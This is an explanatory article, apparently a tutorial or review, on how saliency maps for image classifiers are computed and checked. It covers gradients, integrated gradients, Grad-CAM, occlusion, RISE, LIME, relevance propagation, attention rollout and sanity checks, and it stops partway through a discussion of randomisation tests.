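# Saliency maps for image classification and their agreement with what people point to

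## What a saliency map is and three questions to ask of it

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influenced the label an image classifier gave it. An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. The map holds a score for every pixel or small patch of pixels, and software usually draws the scores as a heat map over the picture, with the warmest colours where the scores are highest. Researchers make these maps because most classifiers are now neural networks, which learn from very many labelled pictures and consist of millions of numbers rather than a rule that anyone can read. Many researchers also ask people to mark the regions that matter for a label, compare those marks with the map, and count a close match in the classifier's favour. Researchers disagree about how much weight to give a close match.

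In an invented example, a classifier labels a photograph of an orange and black butterfly "viceroy", and its saliency map is brightest over the hindwing. When asked what makes this a viceroy, a butterfly expert draws a line along the narrow black band that crosses the same hindwing, so the map and the expert's line seem to agree.

Viceroys look very similar to monarchs, probably because both species taste bad to predators and have come to share a warning pattern, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Monarch Butterfly Identification Guide*. The expert has good grounds, because the Alabama Butterfly Atlas, in *Viceroy* (2020), lists several differences but flags only the black line across the hindwing as a reliable diagnostic marker. The viceroy also has one prominent row of white marks in its black wing borders where the monarch has two, and a dark wedge with a few white spots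 on the forewing. It is smaller too, with a wingspan of 6.3 to 8.6 cm against 8.6 to 12.4 cm in Journey North's *Identifying monarch lookalikes*, though a photograph without a scale doesn't show this. Journey North's *Mistaken ID* warns people who report sightings that the line can be "surprisingly faint". A classifier could therefore reach the right label from the border or the wedge without using the line.

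### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph reaches the classifier as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, a set of Stanford course notes, describes the whole network as a single function from raw pixels to class scores. A class score, or logit, is one number for one label, and the classifier predicts the label with the highest score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), an early and influential paper on saliency maps for classifiers, used a network with 1,000 labels trained on 1.2 million photographs. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the right labels tend to score highest.

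A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If S_c is the score of label c, its probability is

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k),

where the sum runs over all the labels. Since every score appears in the denominator, the probability of a label can rise while its own score stays put. Suppose a classifier knows only two labels and scores the photograph 6 for "viceroy" and 4 for "monarch". The probability of "viceroy" is 88%. If some change to the picture lowers the monarch score to 2, that probability climbs to 98%, although nothing has been added to the case for a viceroy. Simonyan and colleagues avoided this complication by working with the class score. The label whose score a map explains is the target class, and it need not be the label that won: the same photograph also has a map for "monarch".

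Many classifiers are convolutional networks. Their basic part is the filter, a small grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. In an example from Desai and Li's (2025) course slides, a filter of 5 by 5 by 3 weights slides across an image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. The filter fits in 28 positions across and 28 down, so it produces a 28 by 28 grid of numbers, called a feature map or activation map. The values are high wherever the image resembles the pattern in the filter, which might be a dark stripe on a light background. Six filters give six feature maps, and the next layer applies its own filters to the stack of six, as the first layer did to the image. Between layers the network usually sets negative values to zero and shrinks the maps by pooling, for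 instance by keeping the largest value in each small block. Later feature maps are therefore coarser, but they respond to more complex patterns.

Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) point out in another Stanford lecture that convolution and pooling both preserve the two-dimensional structure of the picture. A cell in the upper left of a late feature map still corresponds to the upper left of the picture. Many saliency methods depend on this, since they take the last feature maps, weight them by their importance for the target class, and enlarge the result to overlay it on the picture.

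A vision transformer, the other common design, first cuts the image into patches. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and the network turns each patch into a list of numbers. In a step called attention, the network updates each patch's list with a weighted mixture of the lists of all the patches, using weights it computes anew for each image. After a dozen or so rounds, the final layer computes the class scores from a summary of all the patches. By then a hindwing patch's list may also hold information about the forewing or the leaf behind it.

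A map computed at a given layer has one value per grid cell and cannot resolve anything smaller, as Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) observe in *SVD-Fusion CAM*. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), each cell of a 14 by 14 map covered 16 by 16 pixels of a photographed hand, so the maps picked out the region that mattered but could not separate one finger from the next. In a photograph divided the same way, the viceroy's black line might be four pixels wide, and any cell that contains it would also contain orange wing on either side. The map therefore marks part of the wing where the expert marked only the line, and part of their apparent agreement comes from this coarseness.

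### Two senses of "saliency"

The word "saliency" is older than these maps, and vision researchers use it differently, to mean how strongly something draws the eye. Itti and Koch (2001), in *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention*, give the example of a red dinner jacket among black tuxedos, which attracts attention whatever the onlooker is doing. This response takes roughly 25 to 50 milliseconds per item, while a deliberate shift of attention takes 200 milliseconds or more. In 1985, Koch and Ullman had already built a model of attention around a "saliency map" that encodes how conspicuous each location in a scene is. In their model, attention visits locations in order, starting with the most conspicuous.

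A map of that sort requires no classifier and no label. If the butterfly sits next to a bright red flower, the flower may well be the most salient thing in the photograph, even though it has no bearing on the butterfly's species. Simonyan and colleagues used the same term for a ranking of pixels by their influence on a class score. This is the sense that matters for classifiers, and the map it describes changes with the classifier and the target class.

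Some studies involve both senses. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, scored a map of conspicuous spots, made without a classifier, alongside the maps of several mammogram classifiers to find out how much of the result the images alone could explain. Eye tracking also mixes the two senses, because people look at what is relevant to the task but also at what is merely bright or odd. A record of where people looked is therefore a less direct answer to "what makes this a viceroy?" than a line they drew on purpose.

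### Faithfulness, agreement and reasoning

Someone who sees a saliency map highlight the hindwing may conclude that the classifier used the hindwing, that it used what an expert would use, or that it told the viceroy from the monarch the way an expert does. Each of these conclusions needs its own evidence.

*Does the map reflect the classifier?* This is the question of faithfulness. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, requires the map to identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no other region. Nobody can check this by inspecting the map, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make this argument about language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, but it also applies to image classifiers. In an example from the textbook chapter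 *Saliency Maps*, a network labelled a photograph of a dog behind a book as "greyhound", with a probability of 35%. Grad-CAM, a popular method, produced a map that highlighted the book and left out the dog. The network may have relied on something near the book, or the map may have been wrong. The only way to find out is to change the image or the network and measure what happens to the score.

*Does the map match what people point to?* People can answer this question of agreement by measuring how much the map overlaps with the area an expert outlined. A low score is harder to interpret. Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, trained two networks on the same bird photographs, differing only in the random numbers they started from. On the same picture, each network's map highlighted only one of the two field marks that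 birdwatchers use. An expert will often mark all the good cues, but a network can rely on just one if it is sufficient, so poor agreement with the expert would not make either map unfaithful.

Some researchers nevertheless put agreement first. *There is More to Attention* (2025) argues that measures of how well a map matches human perception should take precedence over other criteria, since the maps are meant for people to interpret. *AI-Generated Images* (2026) ranks saliency methods by how similar their maps are to regions that survey participants marked, although it states that this measures how meaningful a map looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to conflate how convincing an explanation is with how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does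 not reflect how the model reached it. This may be worse than having no explanation. Their position seems stronger when the aim is to find out what a classifier does, because researchers who keep the methods whose maps look most human will tend to discard the maps that would have exposed a fault.

A well-known case shows that a saliency map can be faithful to a classifier without agreeing with what people would point to. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older type of classifier. Both did well on the same collection of 9,963 photographs. For certain pictures of horses, the neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's map was most intense in the lower left corner, where a small tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse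 pictures had such a tag, and no one had noticed. When the researchers cut the tag out, the older classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened considerably, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

Nobody asked to mark the horse would have marked the corner, so that map agreed poorly with people. But the tests with the tag support the map as an account of what the classifier used. The tag is a spurious feature, meaning that it appears with the label in the training images but doesn't make the label correct. Conversely, a map can highlight a tumour while the classifier relies on something elsewhere in the image. Because of this possibility, Jaheen tested separately whether mammogram classifiers depended on the tumour at all.

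*Does the map show how the region led to the label?* Even if the glow on the hindwing is faithful and matches the expert's line, it doesn't show whether the classifier responded to the line, the shade of orange around it or the pattern of the veins. Rudin (2018) made this objection to saliency maps in general in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that they can locate the relevant part of an image but leave out what the network does with it. Experts also describe what they see in the regions they point to. Pazzani and colleagues recorded a birdwatcher identifying a Bell's vireo from a photograph, who circled the bill and said that it was slightly thicker than a warbler's, then circled the eye and described faint spectacles and a broken ring. A heat map would have shown the circled regions without these descriptions.

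The birdwatcher and the butterfly expert were also ruling out rivals. The black line explains why the label should be "viceroy" and not "monarch". A map that explains the choice of one label over a named rival is called a contrastive map. An ordinary saliency map only addresses "why a viceroy?", and the orange wings are good evidence for that because most butterflies on the list are not orange. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that the field has never settled which of these questions its maps are meant to answer. The expert's line and an ordinary map may not match simply because they answer different questions.

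### Who asks

Developers look for faults, so a faithful map that disagrees with people is useful to them. Finding these faults is difficult when there are many maps to check. The neural network in the horse study also had a fault. For some aeroplane pictures, it relied on the plain blue padding that the software had added at the edges to make them square. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they checked the maps by eye and discovered it only after a program had sorted the maps into groups. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, published tools for doing this across whole collections of images. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, sorted pictures by how the map relates to the human marks, and used the result with prospective users to decide whether a model deserved trust.

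A radiologist has one patient's scan and little opportunity to test the classifier. When a saliency map highlights a lesion, radiologists tend to take it as evidence that the cancer score is based on the lesion. This assumes that the map is faithful.

Vision scientists want to know whether machines and people use the same information, but agreement between their outputs is a weak guide to this. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) fitted several networks to people's ratings of how authentic an image looks. The networks predicted the ratings well, but their maps did not reveal which cues the people had relied on.

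## Computing a saliency map for one classification

Computing a saliency map requires a trained classifier, an image, a target class and a way of measuring influence. Some methods alter the image and record how the class score changes. Others trace the score back through the layers of the network. These methods often produce different maps for the same image because they define influence differently.

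### The plain gradient

If a classifier simply added up weighted pixel values, the weight of a pixel would say how much the score rises when that pixel gets one unit brighter. A neural network is far more complicated, but for very small changes to one photograph it behaves almost like a weighted sum. Simonyan and colleagues use the weights of this local approximation as their map. These weights are the partial derivatives of the class score at the photograph x⁰, and together they make up the gradient:

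w_i = ∂S_c/∂x_i, evaluated at x = x⁰.

Software computes all the derivatives in one backward pass, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the score back to the pixels. A colour pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value.

The map has a value for every pixel, but it often looks like scattered specks. According to *Saliency Maps*, the derivative fluctuates greatly at small scales because training rewards correct labels but not smooth gradients.

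The gradient also measures only the effect of a tiny change, which can differ greatly from what a feature has already contributed. Let x be the darkness of the viceroy's black line, and suppose that the line adds f(x) = min(x, 1) to the score. Extra darkness then raises the score only until x reaches 1. In the photograph, x is 2, so making the line slightly paler wouldn't change the score. The gradient is therefore 0, and the map doesn't mark the line even though removing the line would lower the score by 1, a problem called saturation.

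### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the same function to introduce a remedy. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image x′ with nothing in it to recognise, usually a black one, and fades it step by step into the photograph x. It computes the gradient at every step, averages the results, and multiplies each pixel's average by the amount the pixel has changed:

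IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

F is the output to explain, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. For the black line, the baseline is 0 and the path passes through the values 2α. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path, until 2α reaches 1, and 0 for the second half. Its average is therefore 0.5, and multiplying that by the change from the baseline, 2 − 0, gives 1, which is the amount the line adds to the score.

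The values for all the pixels always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a limited number of steps, so this property also provides a check on the arithmetic. The line's value would be 0.8 with 5 equal steps and 0.96 with 25. Sundararajan and colleagues advise adding steps until the total is close to F(x) − F(x′).

The choice of baseline is a weak point because the factor x_i − x′_i is zero wherever the photograph matches the baseline. With a black baseline, a perfectly black pixel gets no credit, however much it affects the network's output. The viceroy's line is black, so a map could credit the orange on either side and almost nothing on the line itself, and an expert might conclude that the classifier had not used the line. Sundararajan and colleagues also accept random noise as a baseline, since it too contains no signal, but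 they note that black may show edges more cleanly.

In one of their own examples, a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, the method also highlighted pixels on the leaf. They suggest that an object's surroundings may contribute to a prediction. They also concede that they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a fault in the network from a fault in the method, so they argued from axioms instead. One axiom requires that two networks with identical outputs for every input get identical maps. Another requires that features that play the same role get equal credit.

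The axioms narrow the choice of method but don't settle it. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and replace them with four other sets of axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which principled methods disagree. If the output is the smaller of two numbers, 1 and 3, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives all the credit to the 1. Another method, from economics, averages each feature's contribution over every order of adding the features, and it splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

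### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop the backward pass at the last convolutional layer and build the map from its feature maps. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map A^k a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score over the map's Z cells:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij.

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero, an operation that programmers call ReLU:

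L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k).

Suppose that a tiny network has two feature maps of four cells each, written here with the upper row first:

A¹ = [[0, 1], [2, 4]] and A² = [[3, 1], [0, 0]].

The two maps' weights for "viceroy" are 0.5 and −0.2, so the second map responds to a pattern that counts against the label. The weighted sum is [[−0.6, 0.3], [1, 2]]. Replacing the negative value with 0 gives [[0, 0.3], [1, 2]]. The upper left cell lowered the viceroy score, but in the finished map it appears to have had no effect.

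Each feature map has only one weight for the whole picture. If a map that responds to dark stripes gets a high weight, the saliency map highlights every dark stripe in the photograph, including a twig behind the butterfly. Grad-CAM also has trouble with thin objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues used its maps as starting points for outlining objects, the method missed bicycles, and they suspect this was because the maps were only 14 by 14. A black line four pixels wide is at least as difficult for Grad-CAM as a bicycle.

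Guided Grad-CAM recovers detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the output of guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes back only positive signals. When an image contains both a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation produces nearly identical pictures for the two labels. Grad-CAM therefore determines which animal is highlighted in the combined map, while guided backpropagation adds details such as stripes and whiskers.

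*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) describes two other variants of Grad-CAM that keep the weighted sum but set the weights without the gradient. Score-CAM uses each feature map as a mask on the photograph and weights it by the resulting score. Ablation-CAM switches off one feature map at a time and weights it by the fraction of the score that disappears. Both avoid saturated gradients, but they need an extra run of the model for every feature map, and a layer may have hundreds.

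### Covering parts of the picture

The most direct test of whether a region matters is to cover it. Selvaraju and colleagues cite Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, for the practice of hiding patches of an image and classifying what remains. The value of a region U is the loss of score:

D(U) = S_c(x) − S_c(x with U covered).

This method, called occlusion, requires no knowledge of the network's interior. A large patch hides neighbouring features along with the one of interest, while a small patch may hide too little to change the network's output. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found 35 pixels a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

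Occlusion can miss evidence that has a substitute. If a classifier can recognise the viceroy from either the black line or the wing border, hiding just one barely changes the score, so neither shows up in the map. A patch can also add evidence. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, point out that an oval region on a plain canvas may look like a balloon to a classifier.

RISE covers many places at once and at random. It draws a grid of 7 by 7 cells, blacks out each cell with a probability of one half, enlarges the grid with soft edges, shifts it by a random distance and lays it over the photograph. After thousands of such masks, the value of pixel p is

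R(p) = (1 / (N × E[M])) × Σ_i f(x ⊙ m_i) × m_i(p).

Here N is the number of masks, m_i(p) is the share of the pixel's brightness that mask i keeps, E[M] is the average share, and f(x ⊙ m_i) is the classifier's output for the masked photograph. A pixel gets a high value if the output tends to be high when the pixel is visible. Because some masks hide both the line and the border, RISE can detect substitutes that a single moving patch would miss.

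In a RISE map, a pixel with no influence gets the average output over all the masks, not zero, so only differences between pixels are meaningful. The limited number of masks also leaves blotches in the background, especially when the picture contains objects of different sizes. The maps can still be informative. For a photograph of several sheep that a network had also labelled "cow", the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

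Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed a third covering method, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It works for any classifier, including classifiers of text. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) sets out the steps for images. A program first divides the picture into superpixels, which are irregular patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes many copies of the picture, each with a random set of superpixels hidden behind a plain colour, and classifies them all. Finally it fits a weighted sum to the results,

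f(copy) ≈ b + Σ_j w_j z_j,

where z_j is 1 if superpixel j is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. The coefficient w_j becomes the value of every pixel in superpixel j.

The crisp outlines in a LIME map come from the division of the image into superpixels, not from the classifier. They often follow the edge of an object, which makes the map look precise. *LIMEcraft* (2021), a study that used medical images, found the division unacceptable when an image was noisy or something partly covered the object, and let users draw the regions by hand instead. A program could easily merge the viceroy's thin line with the dark veins it crosses.

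The partly grey copies are also unlike any photograph in the training set. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) therefore fills the grey areas with realistic content from an image generator. This makes the copies look more natural, but the map then also depends on the generator, since a good one might restore the black line.

### Relevance propagation

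Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the class score as a quantity to share out. Each unit in the network passes its share, or relevance, back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. In the version that Stefani and colleagues present, unit j receives

R_j = Σ_k [z_jk / (Σ_i z_ik + ε × sign(Σ_i z_ik))] × R_k.

The contribution z_jk is the activity of unit j multiplied by the weight of its connection to unit k. The small number ε prevents division by almost zero. Without ε, the relevance in each layer would add up to the class score, but ε absorbs a little of it. A larger ε therefore makes the map more stable but less complete.

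Relevance propagation can give different answers for networks that behave identically. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two such networks, each with two inputs:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

Both give the same output for every input, and at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 that output is 1. With ε at zero, the rule above assigns 1.5 and −0.5 to the two inputs of f, but 2 and −1 to those of g. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero assigns 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Someone interested only in what a classifier does with its input will see the different values for f and g as a defect of relevance propagation, but someone who wants to know how the classifier computes its answer may find them less troubling, since the two networks compute it differently.

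According to Stefani and colleagues, no single propagation rule suits every layer, so a specialist has to choose a set of rules for each kind of network, and the map depends on that choice.

### Maps for transformers

A saliency map can also be made from a vision transformer's attention weights, but the weights from one layer are not enough, because each patch's representation in the later layers already combines information from several patches. Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) to trace this mixing from the last layer back to the first.

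Each layer has several sets of attention weights, or heads, and rollout averages them into one matrix A. It also allows for skip connections, which carry each patch's previous list of numbers past the attention step unchanged. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) gives the formula for layer l as

Â^l = 0.5 A^l + 0.5 I,

where I is the identity matrix, which stands for a patch keeping its own information. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers adds up every route from the input patches to the final summary. Suppose that in the second of two layers the summary gives a hindwing patch a weight of 0.6, and that in the first layer the hindwing patch gives a leaf patch a weight of 0.5. After halving, this route contributes 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 to the leaf.

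In tests on language tasks, Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout agreed better than raw attention with the effect of blanking out parts of the input. But rollout doesn't use class scores, so a photograph gets the same map for "viceroy", "monarch" and "teapot". It also can't separate evidence for a label from evidence against it, because attention weights are never negative. *There is More to Attention* adds that averaging the heads blurs them. Its method follows each head separately through the layers and keeps only values well above that head's mean.

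*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) combines rollout with relevance propagation so that the map depends on the target class. For each head, the method multiplies the relevance of every attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, and sets negative products to zero. It then averages the heads, adds the identity matrix and multiplies the layers' matrices together, as in rollout. Like Grad-CAM, it omits evidence against the class. A more recent method, AttnLRP, extends the propagation rules to the matrix multiplications and other transformer operations that earlier rules did not cover.

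### Access, cost and detail

The table compares the methods on a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. It uses the number of steps that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for integrated gradients and the settings that Petsiuk and colleagues chose for the three covering methods.

| Method | Access needed | Work for one map | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Network weights | One forward and one backward pass | One pixel |
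| Integrated gradients | Network weights | 20 to 300 gradients | One pixel |
| Grad-CAM | Weights and feature maps of one layer | One forward and part of a backward pass | One cell, often 16 by 16 pixels |
| Occlusion | Inputs and outputs only | 441 runs, for a 64-pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time | Limited by the size of the square |
| RISE | Inputs and outputs only | 4,000 to 8,000 runs | About one 32-pixel cell |
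| LIME | Inputs and outputs only | 1,000 runs | One superpixel |
| Relevance propagation | Weights and activity of every layer, with suitable rules | One forward and one backward pass | One pixel, or one patch in a transformer |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights of every layer | One forward pass | One patch, often 16 by 16 pixels |

A customer who can only send pictures to a company's classifier and read the answers is limited to the covering methods. Researchers with the full network can use any method, but when they have thousands of pictures to explain, they often choose Grad-CAM or a gradient because these are faster.

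### Which question the map answers

Elisha and colleagues classify the questions a saliency map can address along two axes, reference frame and granularity. The reference frame separates pointwise questions ("why viceroy?") from contrastive ones ("why viceroy and not monarch?"). Granularity separates questions about one class from questions about a group of classes ("why butterfly?").

A method that starts from a class score can address any of these questions if it starts from a different number instead:

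- Why viceroy? S_viceroy
- Why viceroy and not monarch? S_viceroy − S_monarch
- Why butterfly? The sum of the scores of all the butterfly labels
- Why butterfly and not beetle? The butterfly sum minus the beetle sum
- Why viceroy and not some other butterfly? S_viceroy minus the sum of the other butterfly scores

Suppose the viceroy score gets 4 of its 6 points from the orange wings and 2 from the black line, while the monarch score of 4 comes entirely from the wings. A pointwise map for "viceroy" is brightest on the orange. In the contrastive map, the orange cancels out and only the line remains. Both maps describe the classifier correctly, but only the contrastive one would match the expert's drawing. A map for "butterfly" would highlight features that raise many butterfly scores together, such as the shape of the wings.

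The last question on the list needs care because Elisha and colleagues add up the rivals' scores without averaging them. The combined score of fifty other butterflies can outweigh the viceroy's own, and the map may then show little more than what the fifty have in common.

The choice between class scores and probabilities also changes the question, often without anyone noticing. With only two labels, the gradient of the viceroy probability is

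∂P_viceroy/∂x_i = P_viceroy × P_monarch × (∂S_viceroy/∂x_i − ∂S_monarch/∂x_i).

This map is the same as the contrastive map, apart from a constant factor. With more labels, the probability depends on how the target's score compares with the scores of all the other labels, and the most probable of those labels have the most weight. Grad-CAM starts from the class score, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues apply RISE to probabilities. Part of any difference between their maps may therefore come from explaining a score in one case and a probability in the other, rather than from the methods themselves.

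Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, apply the contrastive idea to species and other categories that look alike. They noticed that for a photograph of a blue grosbeak, Grad-CAM drew nearly the same map for "blue grosbeak" as for "grandala", another blue bird. The blue body raises both scores, and the main visible difference is the colour of the wings. Finer-CAM subtracts the similar label's weight from the target's weight for every feature map:

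α_k = α_k(target) − γ × α_k(similar).

The number γ sets the strength of the comparison. When γ is 0, the method is ordinary Grad-CAM, and higher values restrict the map to finer details. Zhang and colleagues use 0.6 by default and average the weights over the three most similar labels. The method doesn't need photographs of those labels because the network already computes their scores.

The subtraction has to come before negative values are removed. In the Grad-CAM example above, the weights for "viceroy" were 0.5 and −0.2. If those for "monarch" are 0.4 and −0.4, and γ is 1, the differences are 0.1 and 0.2, and the contrastive map is [[0.6, 0.3], [0.2, 0.4]]. Removing the negative values from each label's map before subtracting gives [[0, 0.3], [0.2, 0.4]] instead, which loses the upper left cell. That cell counts against both labels, but twice as much against "monarch", so it is the best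 reason in the picture for preferring "viceroy". Elisha and colleagues also keep the negative values after subtracting, so their contrastive Grad-CAM also shows the regions that favour the rival label.

The choice of comparison class affects a saliency map as much as the choice of method. For one yellow bird, Grad-CAM highlighted the neck and chest. Finer-CAM highlighted the wing, the head or the back, depending on which of three similar species Zhang and colleagues used for the comparison. A map can therefore be compared fairly with an expert's marks only if both were made using the same comparison class.

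To test whether the highlighted details separate the labels, Zhang and colleagues hid the top 5% of pixels and measured how much more the target's probability fell than that of the most similar label. On a dataset of 525 bird species, the difference was 0.192 for Finer-CAM and 0.174 for Grad-CAM. The gain is modest, and the measure favours Finer-CAM because it is designed to find this difference. On a standard test that tracks only the target's probability, the two methods scored almost the same.

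Selvaraju and colleagues offer another way to find opposing evidence, which doesn't require choosing a rival class. They reverse the sign of the gradient in Grad-CAM, so the map highlights regions whose removal should make the network more confident of the target class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the reversed map for "cat" shows which regions count as evidence against that class.

### Settings that change the picture

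Two people who use the same method on the same network can produce different maps if their settings differ. With Grad-CAM, the first setting to report is the layer. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps computed from earlier layers, which respond to local detail such as edges, were progressively worse at locating objects. In a 200-layer network, the map changed little between most neighbouring layers and more where the feature maps changed size.

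The baseline affects covering methods as well as integrated gradients, because black, grey, blurred and noisy patches each remove something different. Petsiuk and colleagues observe that blurring a small region often achieves little, because a good classifier can infer the missing detail from its surroundings. On the viceroy, a black patch over a black line may hide very little of the line and add a bolder stripe.

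How a saliency map treats positive and negative values can change its meaning. Simonyan and colleagues take absolute values, so evidence for and against a label looks the same. Grad-CAM removes the evidence against the label. To support this choice, Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the highlighted region and compared it with the object's true position. The error rate was 59.65% with negative evidence removed and 74.98% with it kept. This supports removing negative evidence when the aim is to find objects, but it doesn't show that the evidence played no part in the classification. Sundararajan and colleagues kept the signs in their map of a diseased retina. They found positive values around the edges of the lesions and negative values inside, and concluded that the network focused on the boundary. With absolute values, the map would have highlighted the whole of each lesion, and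 a doctor would probably have read it differently.

Smoothing makes noisy maps easier to read. SmoothGrad, the usual technique, adds random noise to the photograph, computes a map for the noisy copy, and averages the maps of many copies:

R_smooth(x) = (1/N) Σ_i R(x + g_i), with g_i drawn from a normal distribution.

*Saliency Maps* repeats the SmoothGrad inventors' advice to use about 50 noisy copies of the image, with a noise level of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values. In its example of a bowl of soup, the plain gradient resembled the afterimage of a bright light, while SmoothGrad highlighted eggs, meat and the area around the chopsticks. However, the averaged map describes the classifier's response to the noisy copies, and noise strong enough to clean up the map may also obscure a faint line.

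The last step is to colour the map, and the colours are easy to misread. In the opening figure of the Grad-CAM paper, red marks the evidence for a label in the Grad-CAM maps, while blue marks it in the occlusion maps beside them. Software also tends to rescale each Grad-CAM map so that its highest value is 1, which gives every map a bright red spot however weak the evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, in ways people could not see, until a network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They take this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust, but it also means that a vivid map for "viceroy" is not evidence that the classifier classified the butterfly as a viceroy.

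## Checking that the map reflects the classifier

A saliency map can outline a butterfly neatly without depending on anything the classifier has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared several kinds of map with the output of an edge detector, a tool that marks sharp transitions in a picture. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to this output, even though an edge detector involves no classifier and no training.

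The viceroy's black line has a sharp edge on either side, so an edge detector would draw it. A saliency method that only traced edges would agree with the expert about this photograph, even if the classifier had relied on the wing border or had never been trained on butterflies. Researchers therefore need to check the map against the classifier before comparing it with anything people have marked.

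Adebayo and colleagues also worked out how a network can produce edges without learning anything. They took a network with one filter of 3 by 3 weights, which sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The derivative of its output l with respect to a pixel is

∂l/∂x_ij = Σ_km a_(i+k, j+m) × w_km,

where the sum runs over the nine filter positions around the pixel, w is a filter weight, and a is 1 where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. Inside an even patch of orange, the pattern of ones and zeros is the same around every pixel, and so is the gradient. Where orange meets black, the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it. This happens with random weights as well as learned ones.

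### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test in which they replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and compute the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned. In the main version, they randomise the output layer first and then work down to the first layer, computing a new map at each stage. For Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet photographs, this took 17 stages.

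A companion test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains new networks on them. These networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. If a map looks the same for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels, it contains no information about the relation between images and labels.

Adebayo and colleagues compared pairs of maps using rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. They computed it with and without the signs of the scores. They also used SSIM, a measure of structural similarity between images. As a baseline, the average similarity between gradient maps and random noise was within 0.002 of zero on every measure.

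The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed as the classifier's weights became random, while those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not. For one X-ray from a competition on estimating children's ages from their bones, guided backpropagation gave nearly indistinguishable maps for a trained network and one with completely random weights. The fine stripes and whiskers in a Guided Grad-CAM map come from guided backpropagation, so they are weak evidence that the classifier used those features.

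When integrated gradients maps showed only absolute values, a bird was still recognisable after several stages of randomising the network, but when the values kept their signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because the method multiplies each averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which copies the photograph into the map. Someone who looked only at the map's brightness could mistake the output of an untrained network for an explanation.

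Later work accepts the idea behind the test but disputes the scoring. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that noise gets an excellent result. One factor in SSIM is

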